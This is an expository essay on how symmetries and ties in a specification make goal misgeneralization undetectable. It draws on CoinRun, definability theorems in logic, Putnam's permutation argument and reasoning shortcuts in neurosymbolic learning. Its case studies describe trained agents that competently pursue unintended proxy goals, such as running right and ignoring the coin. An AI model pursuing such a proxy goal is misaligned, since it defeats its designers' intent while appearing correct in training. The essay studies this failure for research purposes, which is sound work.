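# Symmetries of a Specification as a Source of Undetectable Goal Misgeneralization

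## Specifications, goals and what it means for two goals to fit the same evidence

Engineers rarely write a goal into a machine-learning system directly. Instead, they supply a specification, which is everything meant to determine the goal, such as constraints, a reward function, demonstrations, comparisons between outcomes, or training environments. A learning algorithm then searches for a system that performs well according to the specification. Often several goals fit the specification equally well, so it doesn't determine which one the trained system will pursue. Many of these ambiguities are symmetries, in which two goals, or two things a goal refers to, can be swapped and everything in the specification still holds.

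In CoinRun, a simple platform video game, the agent starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

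A third candidate, "go to the tall wall", also fits the training levels, and Langosco and colleagues had to run further tests before they could prefer "go right" as the description of their agents' behavior. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the same difficulty for a mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese. The mouse's goal could be that particular piece, any cheese, or an end to its hunger, and a single run fits all three.

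### Goal misgeneralization and its neighbours

The CoinRun agents showed goal misgeneralization, in which a system that did well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations.

Goal misgeneralization differs from the problem of a wrong reward function. A designer who wants coins but rewards distance travelled will get an agent that runs. The CoinRun agents earned points only for the coin, so their reward function was right. If the specification includes the training levels, as it should, then the gap was in the levels, which did not settle something the designers cared about.

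Goal misgeneralization also differs from a loss of skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes both failures in a single agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they left its view alone and replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered capably around the obstacles but kept following the bot, even though it was losing points and could observe the losses. Only the second failure counts as goal misgeneralization. It was also the worse one, since the agent finished well below zero, while an agent that acts at random usually scores 0 or 1 on this task.

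Researchers have made the definition precise in different ways. For Langosco and colleagues, an agent has misgeneralized if it scores badly in a new environment and its path there is more probable if a reward maximizer produced it than if a fixed routine with no aim did. Shah and colleagues require only that the behaviour can be viewed as solving some other task well, whether or not the system represents a goal internally, and that the system is capable of the intended task in the new setting. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the strictest definition of the three. The agent must behave optimally for the training objective under every training condition, and under the new conditions it must behave optimally for some other objective while doing very badly by the original. Few real networks would meet this definition, but its strictness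 makes it possible to prove theorems.

### Decision processes, permutations and orbits

To say exactly when two goals are tied, we need a way to write goals down, usually a Markov decision process, which is a model of step-by-step choice. In a simple example, an agent is in the left-hand cell of a row of three cells, which are the *states*. The agent has two *actions*, step left and step right, and a table of transition probabilities gives the chance of landing in each state after each action. In this example, every step succeeds unless the agent steps into a wall, which leaves it where it was. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the current state and action.

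In this setting, a goal is a *reward function* R, which assigns a number to each move from one state to the next, such as 1 for entering the right-hand cell, which ends the episode, and 0 for every other move. A *discount* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, an agent that walks straight across gets its point on the second move, when it is worth 0.9. If the agent bumps into the wall first, the point is worth 0.81. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. "Always step right" is an optimal policy because no other policy has a higher expected discounted total reward.

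Describing symmetry requires more terms. A *permutation* of the cells rearranges their labels, for instance by swapping the two ends. Three cells have six permutations, including the one that changes nothing. A *group* is a collection of reversible changes that includes the change that does nothing, the reverse of each change in the collection, and the result of making any two of its changes in succession. All six permutations form a group. The end swap and the change that does nothing also form a group, because swapping twice restores the original labels.

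The *orbit* of an object is the set of everything the group can turn it into. The six permutations turn a reward for the right-hand cell alone into a reward for the left, middle or right cell, so its orbit has three members. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the word this way for reward functions, where a permutation swaps which states get which rewards. Whether two goals that share an orbit under all possible permutations are hard to tell apart depends on what one can observe. For example, anyone who watches the agent walk to the right can rule out the reward for the left-hand cell.

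### A data source as a function

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) models a data source as a function f that maps the true reward function R to the data that R gives rise to. The data may be a single object, such as a policy, or a probability distribution from which an observer draws samples. If people compare pairs of trajectories (complete records of states and actions), then f(R) is the full ranking of trajectories by their total reward under R. Since f(R) represents everything the source could ever yield, any limit on what it reveals about R does not depend on sample size.

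Two goals R₁ and R₂ are *observationally equivalent*, relative to a source f, when f(R₁) = f(R₂). The *invariance partition* of f divides all reward functions into groups of equivalent ones.

The same construction applies to training. Let f map each objective to the set of policies that are optimal for it in the training environments. When f maps two objectives to the same set, Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. They prove that if a training method can output any agent that is optimal in training, and the two objectives diverge badly enough under some other condition, then the method can output an agent that pursues the wrong objective under that condition. The theorem gives no probability for this outcome, and actual training methods are more likely to produce some agents than others.

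Whether a tie between two goals does any harm depends on how the inferred goal will be used. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) represents this use as a second function g, such as one that returns an optimal policy for an environment of interest. The ambiguity of f is harmless for g if f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂). This condition fails in CoinRun, because "get the coin" and "go right" have the same optimal play on the training levels but different optimal play once the coin moves.

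Ties and symmetries turn out to be the same thing under two descriptions. Let t be a reversible relabelling of goals, a rule that sends every reward function to a reward function, with no two landing on the same one and none left out. Collect all the t for which f(t(R)) = f(R) whatever R is. The do-nothing rule belongs to the collection. If t and u belong, so does their combination, since f(t(u(R))) = f(u(R)) = f(R). So does the reverse of t, since f(t⁻¹(R)) = f(t(t⁻¹(R))) = f(R). The collection is therefore a group, and its orbits are exactly the classes of equivalent goals:

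- If R₂ = t(R₁) for some t in the group, then f(R₂) = f(R₁), so the two goals are equivalent.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), take the t that exchanges R₁ with R₂ and leaves every other goal alone. It never alters the value of f, so it belongs to the group, and it carries R₁ to R₂.

### Why more of the same evidence does not help

Evidence that a symmetry leaves unchanged cannot favour a goal over its image under that symmetry. Suppose f(R) is the probability distribution of a single observation under goal R, and t is a symmetry that preserves f, so f(t(R)) = f(R). Then any set D of n independent observations that could have occurred has the same probability under R and t(R).

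1. P(D | t(R)) = P(D | R), because each observation has the same probability under both goals.
2. By Bayes' rule, P(R | D) / P(t(R) | D) = [P(D | R) / P(D | t(R))] × [P(R) / P(t(R))] = P(R) / P(t(R)).

The odds do not depend on n, so they are the same after a million episodes as they were before the first.

Processing the data more cleverly does not help either. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) includes the general lemma that if two parameters are observationally equivalent, every statistic computed from the data has the same distribution under both. Repeating trials helps only if the distributions differ, even slightly. For example, if one goal gives some event a 50 per cent chance and another gives it 51, enough trials will separate them.

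When goals fit the evidence equally well, which one the learner adopts depends on what it started with. Statisticians know this problem from models whose parameters the data cannot determine, where it is easy to miss because a Bayesian calculation still returns an answer. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) points out that the posterior is well defined as long as the prior is a proper probability distribution. But for a parameter that the data do not directly inform, the posterior, given the other parameters, equals the prior. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) quotes the old warning that "there is no Bayesian free lunch". In a neural network, inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and training algorithm to settle on some solutions more readily than others, plays the role of the prior. Shah and colleagues add the random starting weights as another factor.

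In practice, training can settle on the wrong goal even when the two goals do not fit the evidence equally well. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) consider training in which a fraction α of the levels separate the true goal from a proxy, an unintended goal that calls for the same behaviour on all the other levels. If scores run from 0 to 1, an agent that pursues the proxy everywhere averages at most α below the best possible score. If one level in a thousand separates the goals, training that stops within 0.001 of the best possible score can therefore stop at the proxy.

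### Three sources of ties

Sometimes a description is symmetric. Suppose a robot is told that exactly one of two adjoining rooms is the storeroom, and that the storeroom must stay locked. Every stated relation still holds if the two rooms are swapped, so the robot cannot tell from the instructions which door to lock. Logicians call this kind of swap an automorphism, a relabelling of a structure's elements that leaves all its stated relations unchanged.

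In other cases the reward changes but the optimal behaviour does not. Doubling every reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, and so does potential shaping, which adds to each reward the discounted change in some function of the state. Both change only the reward values and don't swap any parts of the world, so the right-hand cell is still the right-hand cell. Such ties are often harmless, since an agent that maximizes the doubled reward behaves as before.

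The CoinRun tie is an accident of the training data. A coin and the right-hand end of a level are quite different things, and they coincided only because of how the researchers generated the levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study a similar accident, a mouse in a maze whose cheese usually lies in one corner, where moving the cheese elsewhere breaks the tie. They call a level non-distinguishing when every policy optimal for reaching the corner is also optimal for reaching the cheese.

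The argument about orbits shows that one can always call such an accident a symmetry, because swapping "get the coin" with "go right" and keeping every other goal fixed leaves the training data unchanged. But we constructed this swap from the tie, so it can hardly explain the tie.

Suppose each of the three cells gives a reward of either 1 or 0, which makes eight possible goals. If the data include only the number of cells that give a reward of 1, the goals fall into classes of one, three, three and one, and 36 relabellings of the goals (3! × 3!) preserve the data. The six permutations of the cells are enough to generate all of these classes, and we can find them without listing the goals because a count does not depend on position.

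Now suppose that the data include the rewards in the two end cells but not the reward in the middle cell. Each goal then fits the same data as exactly one other goal, as "right only" does with "right and middle", and 16 relabellings of the goals preserve the data. The only permutation of the cells among them is the one that changes nothing. These ties therefore come from the missing data about the middle cell, not from a symmetry of the corridor.

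The distinction also affects which goal a learner is likely to acquire. Goals related by an exact symmetry are the same except for the names of their elements, so a learner whose design treats those elements alike has no basis for preferring one goal, and its choice should be roughly random. Goals that fit the same evidence by accident can differ greatly in how easy they are to learn. Langosco and colleagues expect the proxies that agents pick up to be easier to learn than the intended goal. If they are right, learners in cases like CoinRun will tend to acquire the same goal each time.

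## Why a symmetric theory cannot single out what its terms refer to

The number −1 has two square roots among the complex numbers, and they have the same algebraic properties. Mathematicians call one i and the other −i, and write every complex number as a + bi, where a and b are real numbers. Replacing every a + bi with a − bi swaps the two roots and leaves the real numbers unchanged. This swap preserves sums. It also preserves products, because (a + bi)(c + di) = (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i, and reversing the signs of b and d together reverses only the sign of the last term. The swap is therefore an automorphism. A student could learn every algebraic truth about i and still not know which root the teacher meant.

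The same holds for any structure with an automorphism and any statement of *first-order* logic, which describes objects using named relations together with "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some". An automorphism preserves the simplest statements, such as "x adjoins y", by definition, so it also preserves every statement built from them. For example, if an object makes a statement true, the automorphism maps it to an object that makes the corresponding statement true. Button (2015) observes in *Grades of Discrimination* that objects linked by a symmetry are therefore, in an important sense, impossible to tell apart.

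Shkrob (2026), in *A Structural Framework for Succession*, applies this to the question of which later system, if any, continues an earlier one, for instance after someone copies an AI model. Shkrob calls a criterion structural if it assigns the same status to any two candidates that a symmetry exchanges. When a symmetry exchanges two copies, such a criterion must accept both or neither. For example, x² + 1 splits into the factors x − i and x + i, and nothing in the structure makes either one the sole successor. As Shkrob acknowledges, the result follows directly from the definition. Still, it shows that requiring a single successor is an extra premise, and that anyone who requires one must find an asymmetry elsewhere.

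Propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", has a symmetry that exchanges words as well as truth values, whereas swapping i and −i leaves "plus" and "times" unchanged. "A and B" is true only when both parts are true. If we exchange true and false throughout this rule, we get a compound that is false only when both parts are false, which is the rule for "or". The rule for "not" stays the same. So a reader who took "true" to mean false and "and" to mean or, and vice versa, would get every truth table right. We can rule out this reversed reading once we know what people assert, because they accept "it will rain or it will not", which would be a contradiction if "or" meant and. Researchers who look for a representation of truth inside a neural network face the same ambiguity.

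### When some terms fix another

Alessandro Padoa turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, which he presented at a philosophy congress in Paris in 1900. To show that one term of a theory is not definable from the others, we look for two *models* of the theory (structures in which it is true) that differ only in what that term applies to. If the term had a definition, the other terms would settle what it applies to, and the two models could not differ. We can get such a pair by taking a model and its permuted version, where the permutation changes what this term applies to but keeps the other terms fixed.

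Suppose four rooms stand in a row, numbered 1 to 4 for our own convenience, and a theory describes them using only the relation "adjoins". Reversing the row exchanges 1 with 4 and 2 with 3 but preserves which rooms adjoin. Of the 24 permutations of the rooms, only this reversal and the identity do so. The theory can define "end room" as a room that adjoins exactly one other, but it cannot define "room 1" or "to the left of", because the reversal moves room 1 and swaps left with right. Only four of the 16 sets of rooms are definable: the empty set, the two ends, the two middle rooms, and the whole row. If we mark room 1 and add "marked" to the vocabulary, the structure becomes rigid. Room 2 is then the room that adjoins the marked one, room 3 is the other neighbour of room 2, and all 16 sets are definable.

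In 1926 Adolf Lindenbaum gave an example on the number line, where "between" cannot be defined from "equally far apart". *Tarski on Padoa's method* (Hodges, 2007) reconstructs the proof, which requires a permutation of all the real numbers. The numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are fractions, give a simpler case. Replacing √2 with −√2 throughout keeps equal distances equal, because the replacement preserves subtraction. It does not preserve betweenness, since 1 and 2 stay fixed while √2, which lies between them, moves to −√2, which does not.

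Padoa also claimed the converse, that his method works for every undefinable term. Hodges points out that this is false in general. His counterexample uses arithmetic in a logic strong enough to rule out all unintended models. There are more sets of whole numbers than formulas, so some set has no definition. Hodges adds a new term R, with one axiom for each number, so that R applies to exactly the numbers in that set. The axioms allow only one interpretation of R, so Padoa's two models do not exist, even though R has no definition.

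The converse holds for first-order theories, as Evert Beth proved in 1953. *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* (van Benthem, 2026) states the theorem for a first-order theory T whose vocabulary consists of some terms L and one other predicate P.

- T defines P *implicitly* if any two models of T with the same objects and the same interpretation of L also agree on P.
- T defines P *explicitly* if there is a formula φ(x), using only L, such that T implies that P applies to x exactly when φ(x) is true, for every x.

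Beth's theorem is that the two conditions are equivalent. An explicit definition clearly determines P. It is harder to prove that whenever L determines P, an explicit definition exists. *Three classical theorems* gives the example of "less than" on the real numbers. The usual axioms relating order to addition and multiplication determine it completely, so it must have a definition in terms of those operations: a < b exactly when a + z² = b for some nonzero z. This definition fails for the numbers a + b√2, because many positive numbers of that form have no square root of that form.

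Lars Svenonius proved a theorem about permutations in 1959, and *A Combinatorial Version of the Svenonius Theorem on Definability* (Semenov and Soprunov, 2013) gives a modern form. If a relation R in some structure is not definable from a set of other relations Σ, then some structure that satisfies the same first-order sentences has a permutation that preserves every relation in Σ but not R.

The theorem allows for a second structure because the first may have no suitable permutation. For example, the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, with only the relation "comes right after", form a rigid structure, since 0 comes after nothing and each later number has a fixed place in the line. Yet no first-order formula in this vocabulary defines "even". We can get the permutation by adding a separate row of objects that is endless in both directions, with every second object counted as even. The enlarged structure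 satisfies the same sentences, and shifting the added row by one place preserves "comes right after" but turns even into odd. Finite structures don't need a second structure. Button shows that if two objects in a finite structure satisfy the same formulas, one of its symmetries carries the first to the second.

Svenonius's theorem also has a version for whole theories. If the permutations that preserve L also preserve P in every model of T, then T implies a disjunction of explicit definitions of P in terms of L, though it may not imply any single one. Van Benthem illustrates this with a theory whose only axiom is that P applies either to exactly the things L applies to or to exactly the things L does not. P is undefinable in this theory because we cannot tell which things are P from knowing which are L. But no permutation of the objects reveals this, because in either kind of model, whatever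 preserves L also preserves P. A reader who might have "true" and "false" the wrong way round is in a similar position. Searching a structure for automorphisms can therefore miss an ambiguity in the theory.

### Reinterpreting every term at once

Padoa's permutations hold all the terms but one fixed, whereas the philosopher Hilary Putnam's permutation argument holds none of them fixed. It uses a construction that Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, call push-through. Given any structure and any permutation π of its objects, we carry every name and relation along with π. A name that referred to c now refers to π(c), and a relation that held between a and b now holds between π(a) and π(b). Every sentence has the same truth value as before.

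In one of Putnam's examples, there are exactly as many cats as cherries, and the permutation sends every cat to a cherry. "Cat" now refers to cherries. If Tom is a sleeping cat, "asleep" now applies to the cherry Tom is sent to, so "some cat is asleep" is still true. The truth of what we say about cats therefore cannot make "cat" refer to cats, and Putnam asked what else could.

He had already drawn a more ambitious conclusion in his 1976 presidential address to the American Philosophical Association (Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*). An ideal theory is consistent and elegant and makes no wrong predictions. If the world contains infinitely many things, and the theory implies that it does, then the theory has a model with exactly as many objects as the world. We can match each object in the model with one in the world and interpret the theory's words as referring to the matched objects.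 Under that interpretation, the theory is true. Putnam concluded that it makes no sense to suppose that an ideal theory might be false.

W. V. Quine made a related point with his proxy functions, which are rules that assign each object its own stand-in. The stand-in for a rabbit might be the universe minus that rabbit. If we let "rabbit" apply to these remainders and adjust every other predicate to match, people will accept and reject the same sentences in the same circumstances as before. *The Empirical Under-determination Argument Against Scientific Realism for Dual Theories* (De Haro, 2021) explains that Quine counted two empirically equivalent formulations as a single theory if switching predicates in one of them makes the two identical.

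The permutation argument differs from the point about i and −i. Push-through works for any permutation of any structure, even a rigid one, because it moves the relations too. The point about i and −i needs a nontrivial automorphism, which must preserve the relations, and some structures have none.

In the row of four rooms, if we exchange rooms 1 and 2 and carry "adjoins" along, rooms 1 and 3 count as adjoining, although room 2 lies between them. Each of the 24 permutations gives an interpretation in this way, and all 24 satisfy the same sentences. But a visitor who can walk through the building and check which rooms really adjoin can reject 22 of them. The remaining two come from the automorphisms, and checking which rooms adjoin will not separate them. If someone has painted the mark on room 1 and the visitor can see it, only one interpretation is left.

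Putnam's argument therefore depends on the claim that nothing fixes what any of our words refer to, whereas i remains ambiguous even if everyone agrees on what "plus" and "times" mean.

### Causes, natural properties and "just more theory"

An obvious reply to Putnam is that causation fixes what our words refer to, since people use the word "cat" as they do because of their dealings with cats, not cherries. Putnam anticipated this reply and argued that how "causes" refers is as puzzling as how "cat" does. If we add a causal theory of reference to our other beliefs, we have only added more theory, which the permutation also reinterprets. "Causes" then refers to some other relation, which connects the word "cat" with cherries.

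Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that this confuses an interpretation that makes our account of the constraint true with one that conforms to the constraint itself. If reference depends on causation, then the cherry interpretation is wrong because cherries do not cause people to say "cat", even though the interpretation makes the sentence "cats cause people to say 'cat'" true. Lewis admitted that nobody can win this debate against a determined sceptic, who will ask of each answer how its words got their reference. But he thought that this showed something about the rules of debate, and that the answer might still be correct. Button and Walsh similarly argue that if causation does fix reference, then to reinterpret the word "causation" is to misinterpret it.

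The reply seems right to me in substance, but only the distinction it draws matters here. Adding another sentence to a robot's instructions may only add more theory, while a camera that responds to one room and not the other constrains the interpretation directly.

Lewis preferred a different constraint, which he took from G. H. Merrill. On this view, classes that reflect real similarities are more eligible to be what a word refers to than gerrymandered ones. Green things, for example, make a better class than "grue" things, which are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. For Lewis, the best interpretation balances making our theory true against giving our words eligible referents. Cherries are a good class, so the problem with the cherry interpretation must lie in what it assigns to other words. If the permutation exchanges cats and cherries and leaves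 everything else alone, for example, then "animal" has to apply to dogs, horses and cherries but not to cats. Lewis's solution requires a metaphysical commitment that van Fraassen (1997), in *Putnam's Paradox*, calls anti-nominalism, the view that classes are real and divide into natural and arbitrary ones.

Eligibility does not help when a symmetry is exact, because the candidates are equally natural. This is true of the two square roots of −1, and of left and right. Causation can help, but only where someone stands in a different causal relation to each candidate, and nobody has causal contact with i or −i. Button and Walsh think the permutation argument is more threatening in mathematics for this reason. It is hard to say what could connect the numeral "27" with 27 rather than with some other object.

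### Explaining left and right to a distant planet

Suppose we are exchanging messages with beings on a distant planet and want to explain which side we call "left". We can send only words, and there is no lopsided object, such as a constellation, that we and they can both see. Martin Gardner called this the Ozma problem in his 1964 book *The Ambidextrous Universe*. Until 1956 most physicists assumed that the mirror image of any physical process was also physically possible, a principle called conservation of parity. If that were so, every law of physics we could send would still be true as read by recipients who took "left" to mean right and "right" to mean left.

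In 1956 Chien-Shiung Wu and a group at the US National Bureau of Standards tested the principle. They cooled radioactive cobalt-60 almost to absolute zero, used a magnetic field to line up the spins of its nuclei, and counted the electrons that came out as the nuclei decayed. More electrons came out in one direction than in the opposite one. Seen from the side where more electrons arrived, the nuclei spun clockwise. In a mirror image of the experiment they would spin anticlockwise from that side, and that result does not occur in nature. The group published its findings in 1957.

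So we can send instructions for the experiment and explain that, from where this observer stands, the top of each nucleus moves to the right. In Beth's terms, "right" now has an explicit definition in a vocabulary that contains neither "right" nor "left". The message still consists of words, but it works because the recipients can carry out the experiment, and its result differs between the two readings.

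If the recipients and their cobalt were made of antimatter, however, the emitted particles would favour the opposite side, and the recipients would learn the words the wrong way round. Wu's experiment had shown that mirror symmetry is broken, but a combined symmetry, which exchanges left with right and matter with antimatter, might still have held. In 1964 James Cronin, Val Fitch and their colleagues found that the decays of particles called neutral kaons violate the combined symmetry too.

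### How common symmetry is

Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi proved in 1963 that almost all finite graphs are rigid, meaning that they have no automorphism besides the trivial one. A graph is a set of points with lines between some of them. If we toss a coin for each pair of points to decide whether to draw a line, the chance that the resulting graph is not rigid shrinks to zero as the number of points grows.

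A rough calculation shows why. Exchanging two particular points is an automorphism only if each of the other n − 2 points has lines to both or to neither, which has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ⁻². There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of points, so the expected number of exchanges that are automorphisms is 45/256, or about 0.18, with 10 points and less than 0.001 with 20. Permutations that move more points have to preserve more lines, and in large graphs automorphisms of this kind are rarer still.

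This gives some hope that rich theories can single out what their terms refer to. Our concepts stand in many relations to one another, and if the pattern is at all like a random graph, only one way of matching words to things will preserve them all. But this hope depends on something outside the theory to fix the relations, since rigidity does not prevent push-through.

Near-symmetries are a further difficulty. Exchanging two points in a random graph of 100 points changes, on average, 98 of the 4,950 facts about which pairs are joined by lines, so about 98 per cent stay the same. A learner that tolerates errors of 2 per cent could therefore settle on the wrong assignment, much as training that stops just short of the best possible score can stop at a proxy. The symmetry group includes only exact symmetries, so it does not reveal this risk. UC Santa Barbara's *Sharpening Occam's Razor*, an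 article about work by the philosopher Thomas Barrett and two co-authors, makes a related point with ink blots: two blots may both lack any symmetry though one is far more irregular. Similarly, the marked row of four rooms has no more symmetry than a random graph, but only because one daub of paint removes it.

The problem is worse for sparse specifications, because they can have many exact symmetries. If a random graph of 100 points has an average of only two lines per point, about 13 points will have no lines, and we can rearrange those 13 freely without changing the graph. A specification that names many things but relates few of them to anything else can be rearranged in the same way. Designers also tend to reuse parts. An office building may have forty identical rooms, which give its floor plan symmetries that a random graph of the same size would almost certainly lack.

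## Symmetries of constraint sets and wrongly learned concepts

Suppose a self-driving car must stop whenever there is a pedestrian or a red light ahead. Its designers write this rule in logic and train a neural network to report, from the camera image, which of the two is present. For each training image, they give the network only the right decision, stop or go, without telling it whether the image contains a pedestrian. Systems in which a network turns raw inputs into concepts and fixed rules turn those concepts into decisions are called *neurosymbolic*.

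*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin et al., 2026) uses this example to show that correct decisions can rest on wrong concepts. The two parts of an "or" are interchangeable, so the car still stops when it should even if the network reports every pedestrian as a red light. The confusion does no harm until the rules change. Suppose a new rule lets the car drive on in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the street. If the network reports a pedestrian as a red light, the car will keep going in an emergency.

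In the terms of the previous section, the rule is a theory that contains the words "pedestrian" and "red light", and the network supplies an interpretation of them. Training checks only whether the decisions are correct under that interpretation.

To count the interpretations that pass, we assume that the network's report depends only on whether an image contains a pedestrian, a red light, both or neither. When there is neither, the network must report neither, or the car will stop for no reason. In each of the other three cases, it can report any of the three combinations that mean "stop". So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 interpretations pass, and one of them is correct. Exchanging pedestrians and red lights throughout is only one of the other 26. Another is to report a red light and no pedestrian in all three cases, which isn't a symmetry because it merges cases and so can't be reversed.

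### Shortcuts as extra solutions

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat the learning of concepts as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which one looks for values that satisfy a list of constraints. Imagine that a network has sorted images of handwritten digits into piles, one pile for each digit, but has yet to learn which digit each pile shows. The problem has four parts:

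- a set N of piles, or neural outputs
- a set S of labels, such as the digits 0 to 3
- a set C of constraints on mappings φ, where a mapping gives each pile a label
- the intended mapping φ*, which satisfies the constraints.

A mapping is *valid* if it satisfies every constraint. A *reasoning shortcut* is any valid mapping other than φ*, and a problem without one is *shortcut-free*. Takemura and colleagues mostly consider one-to-one mappings, which use each label exactly once. Their definition of a reasoning shortcut identifies which mistakes a network could make without being penalized in training, but not how likely it is to make them.

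In their first example, there are four piles, n₀ to n₃, and four digits, 0 to 3. The constraints are φ(n₀) + φ(n₃) = 3 and φ(n₁) + φ(n₂) = 3. The intended mapping gives each pile the digit in its name, which we can write as (0, 1, 2, 3). Only 0 + 3 and 1 + 2 add up to 3. We can therefore choose which of these pairs goes to n₀ and n₃, and then the order of the digits within each pair, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 valid mappings:

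- (0, 1, 2, 3), (0, 2, 1, 3), (3, 1, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 1, 0)
- (1, 0, 3, 2), (1, 3, 0, 2), (2, 0, 3, 1) and (2, 3, 0, 1).

Seven of the eight are shortcuts.

Takemura and colleagues define the *automorphism group* of such a problem as the set of permutations σ of the labels such that, whenever φ is a valid mapping, applying φ and then σ also gives a valid mapping. The permutation need not preserve each individual constraint. In the sum problem, swapping 1 and 2 is an automorphism. Swapping 0 and 1 is not, because it turns (0, 1, 2, 3) into (1, 0, 2, 3), where the first and last digits add up to 4. Swapping 0 with 1 and 2 with 3 at the same time is an automorphism. Of the 24 permutations, 8 are automorphisms, and applying them to the intended mapping produces all eight valid mappings, so the shortcuts and the intended mapping form a single orbit.

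### Why ruling out swaps is not enough

An obvious test for shortcuts is to try every swap of two labels. Takemura and colleagues call a set of constraints *discriminative* if no swap turns a valid mapping into another valid mapping. With one-to-one mappings, every shortcut-free problem passes this test, since such a swap would produce a second solution. The sum problem fails it because we can swap 1 and 2.

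A problem can pass the test and still have shortcuts. Suppose there are three piles and the digits 0, 1 and 2, arranged in a circle so that 0 comes after 2 (counting modulo 3). The constraints are that φ(n₁) is the successor of φ(n₀), and φ(n₂) is the successor of φ(n₁). The intended mapping is (0, 1, 2). Swapping 0 and 1 gives (1, 0, 2), which breaks the first constraint because the successor of 1 is 2. The other swaps also fail, since each reverses the direction of the circle. Rotating the circle preserves both constraints and gives the shortcuts (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). The automorphism group consists of the three rotations, including the one that changes nothing.

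One might think that the sum problem has shortcuts because its constraints fall into two unconnected parts, with nothing to link n₀ and n₃ to n₁ and n₂. But the successor constraints link all three piles, and there are still shortcuts. Conversely, a problem in separate parts can be shortcut-free. Takemura and colleagues show this with MNIST-Half, a task that uses the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its constraints are

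- φ(n₀) + φ(n₀) = 0
- φ(n₀) + φ(n₁) = 1
- φ(n₂) + φ(n₃) = 5
- φ(n₂) + φ(n₄) = 6.

The first two constraints give n₀ the digit 0 and n₁ the digit 1. If the mapping is one-to-one, 2, 3 and 4 remain for the other piles. Of these, only 2 + 3 makes 5 and only 2 + 4 makes 6. Since n₂ is in both sums, it must be 2, which makes n₃ 3 and n₄ 4. Without the one-to-one requirement, there are two shortcuts, (0, 1, 3, 2, 3) and (0, 1, 4, 1, 2).

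A constraint set can have more than one solution even if its automorphism group is trivial, meaning that it contains only the permutation that changes nothing. For example, adding the constraint that φ(n₀) is not 2 to the successor problem removes (2, 0, 1) and leaves (0, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 0). The only permutation that turns (0, 1, 2) into (1, 2, 0) is a rotation, but it also turns (1, 2, 0) into (2, 0, 1), which is no longer valid. The trivial permutation is therefore the only automorphism. There is still a shortcut, because a shortcut only needs a permutation that turns the intended solution into another valid one, whereas an automorphism must turn every solution into a valid one.

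Takemura and colleagues prove that if the symmetry group is trivial, no symmetry maps one solution to a different one. This is much weaker than proving that there is only one solution, and they leave open what would guarantee uniqueness in general.

### Searching for shortcuts directly

The symmetry group does not determine whether a problem has shortcuts, so one can search for a second solution instead, though this is hard in the worst case. Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a problem is shortcut-free is coNP-complete. Anyone who finds a shortcut can verify it quickly, but no known method can always quickly prove that none exist. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, as hard as counting the ways to make a logical formula true, and finding the smallest repair from a list of candidate constraints is NP-hard.

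The proof turns any formula of propositional logic into a concept-learning problem. The intended mapping always satisfies the constraints. Every other mapping that passes some basic checks encodes a true or false value for each of the formula's variables, and it is valid only if these values make the formula true. The problem has exactly as many shortcuts as the formula has solutions, so a fast test for shortcuts would also be a fast test for whether a formula can be true.

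These results concern the hardest cases, and realistic problems may be easier. Takemura and colleagues searched eight benchmark tasks, each in about half a second or less. They stopped each search at 10,000 solutions, so the entries marked "capped" are minimum counts.

| Benchmark | Neural outputs | Shortcuts, any mapping | Shortcuts, one-to-one mappings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-XOR | 2 | 1 | 1 |
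| MNIST-Half | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | 10 | 35 | 1 |
| MNIST-Math | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| BDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 (capped) | at least 10,000 (capped) |
| SDD-OIA (driving) | 21 | at least 10,000 (capped) | at least 10,000 (capped) |
| CLE4EVR (rendered objects) | 8 | at least 10,000 (capped) | 5,759 |
| Kandinsky (coloured shapes) | 8 | at least 10,000 (capped) | 3,455 |

The zeros are the most informative entries. Adding constraints can only remove solutions, so if a few constraints already rule out every shortcut, the full training data cannot introduce one. The large numbers are harder to interpret. For the last four tasks, Takemura and colleagues used two to eight made-up examples in place of the full data, so the real tasks may have fewer shortcuts. However, they also cut Kandinsky from 18 concepts to 8, which lowers its count.

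### Attributes with different values

If an automorphism turns one shortcut into another, we can regard the two as the same mistake with different names. We would then like to know how many of the alternative solutions in real tasks are due to automorphisms. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) points out that we cannot use the definition above to find this number for the last four benchmarks in the table, because the definition applies one permutation of one set of labels everywhere and requires as many labels as positions to fill.

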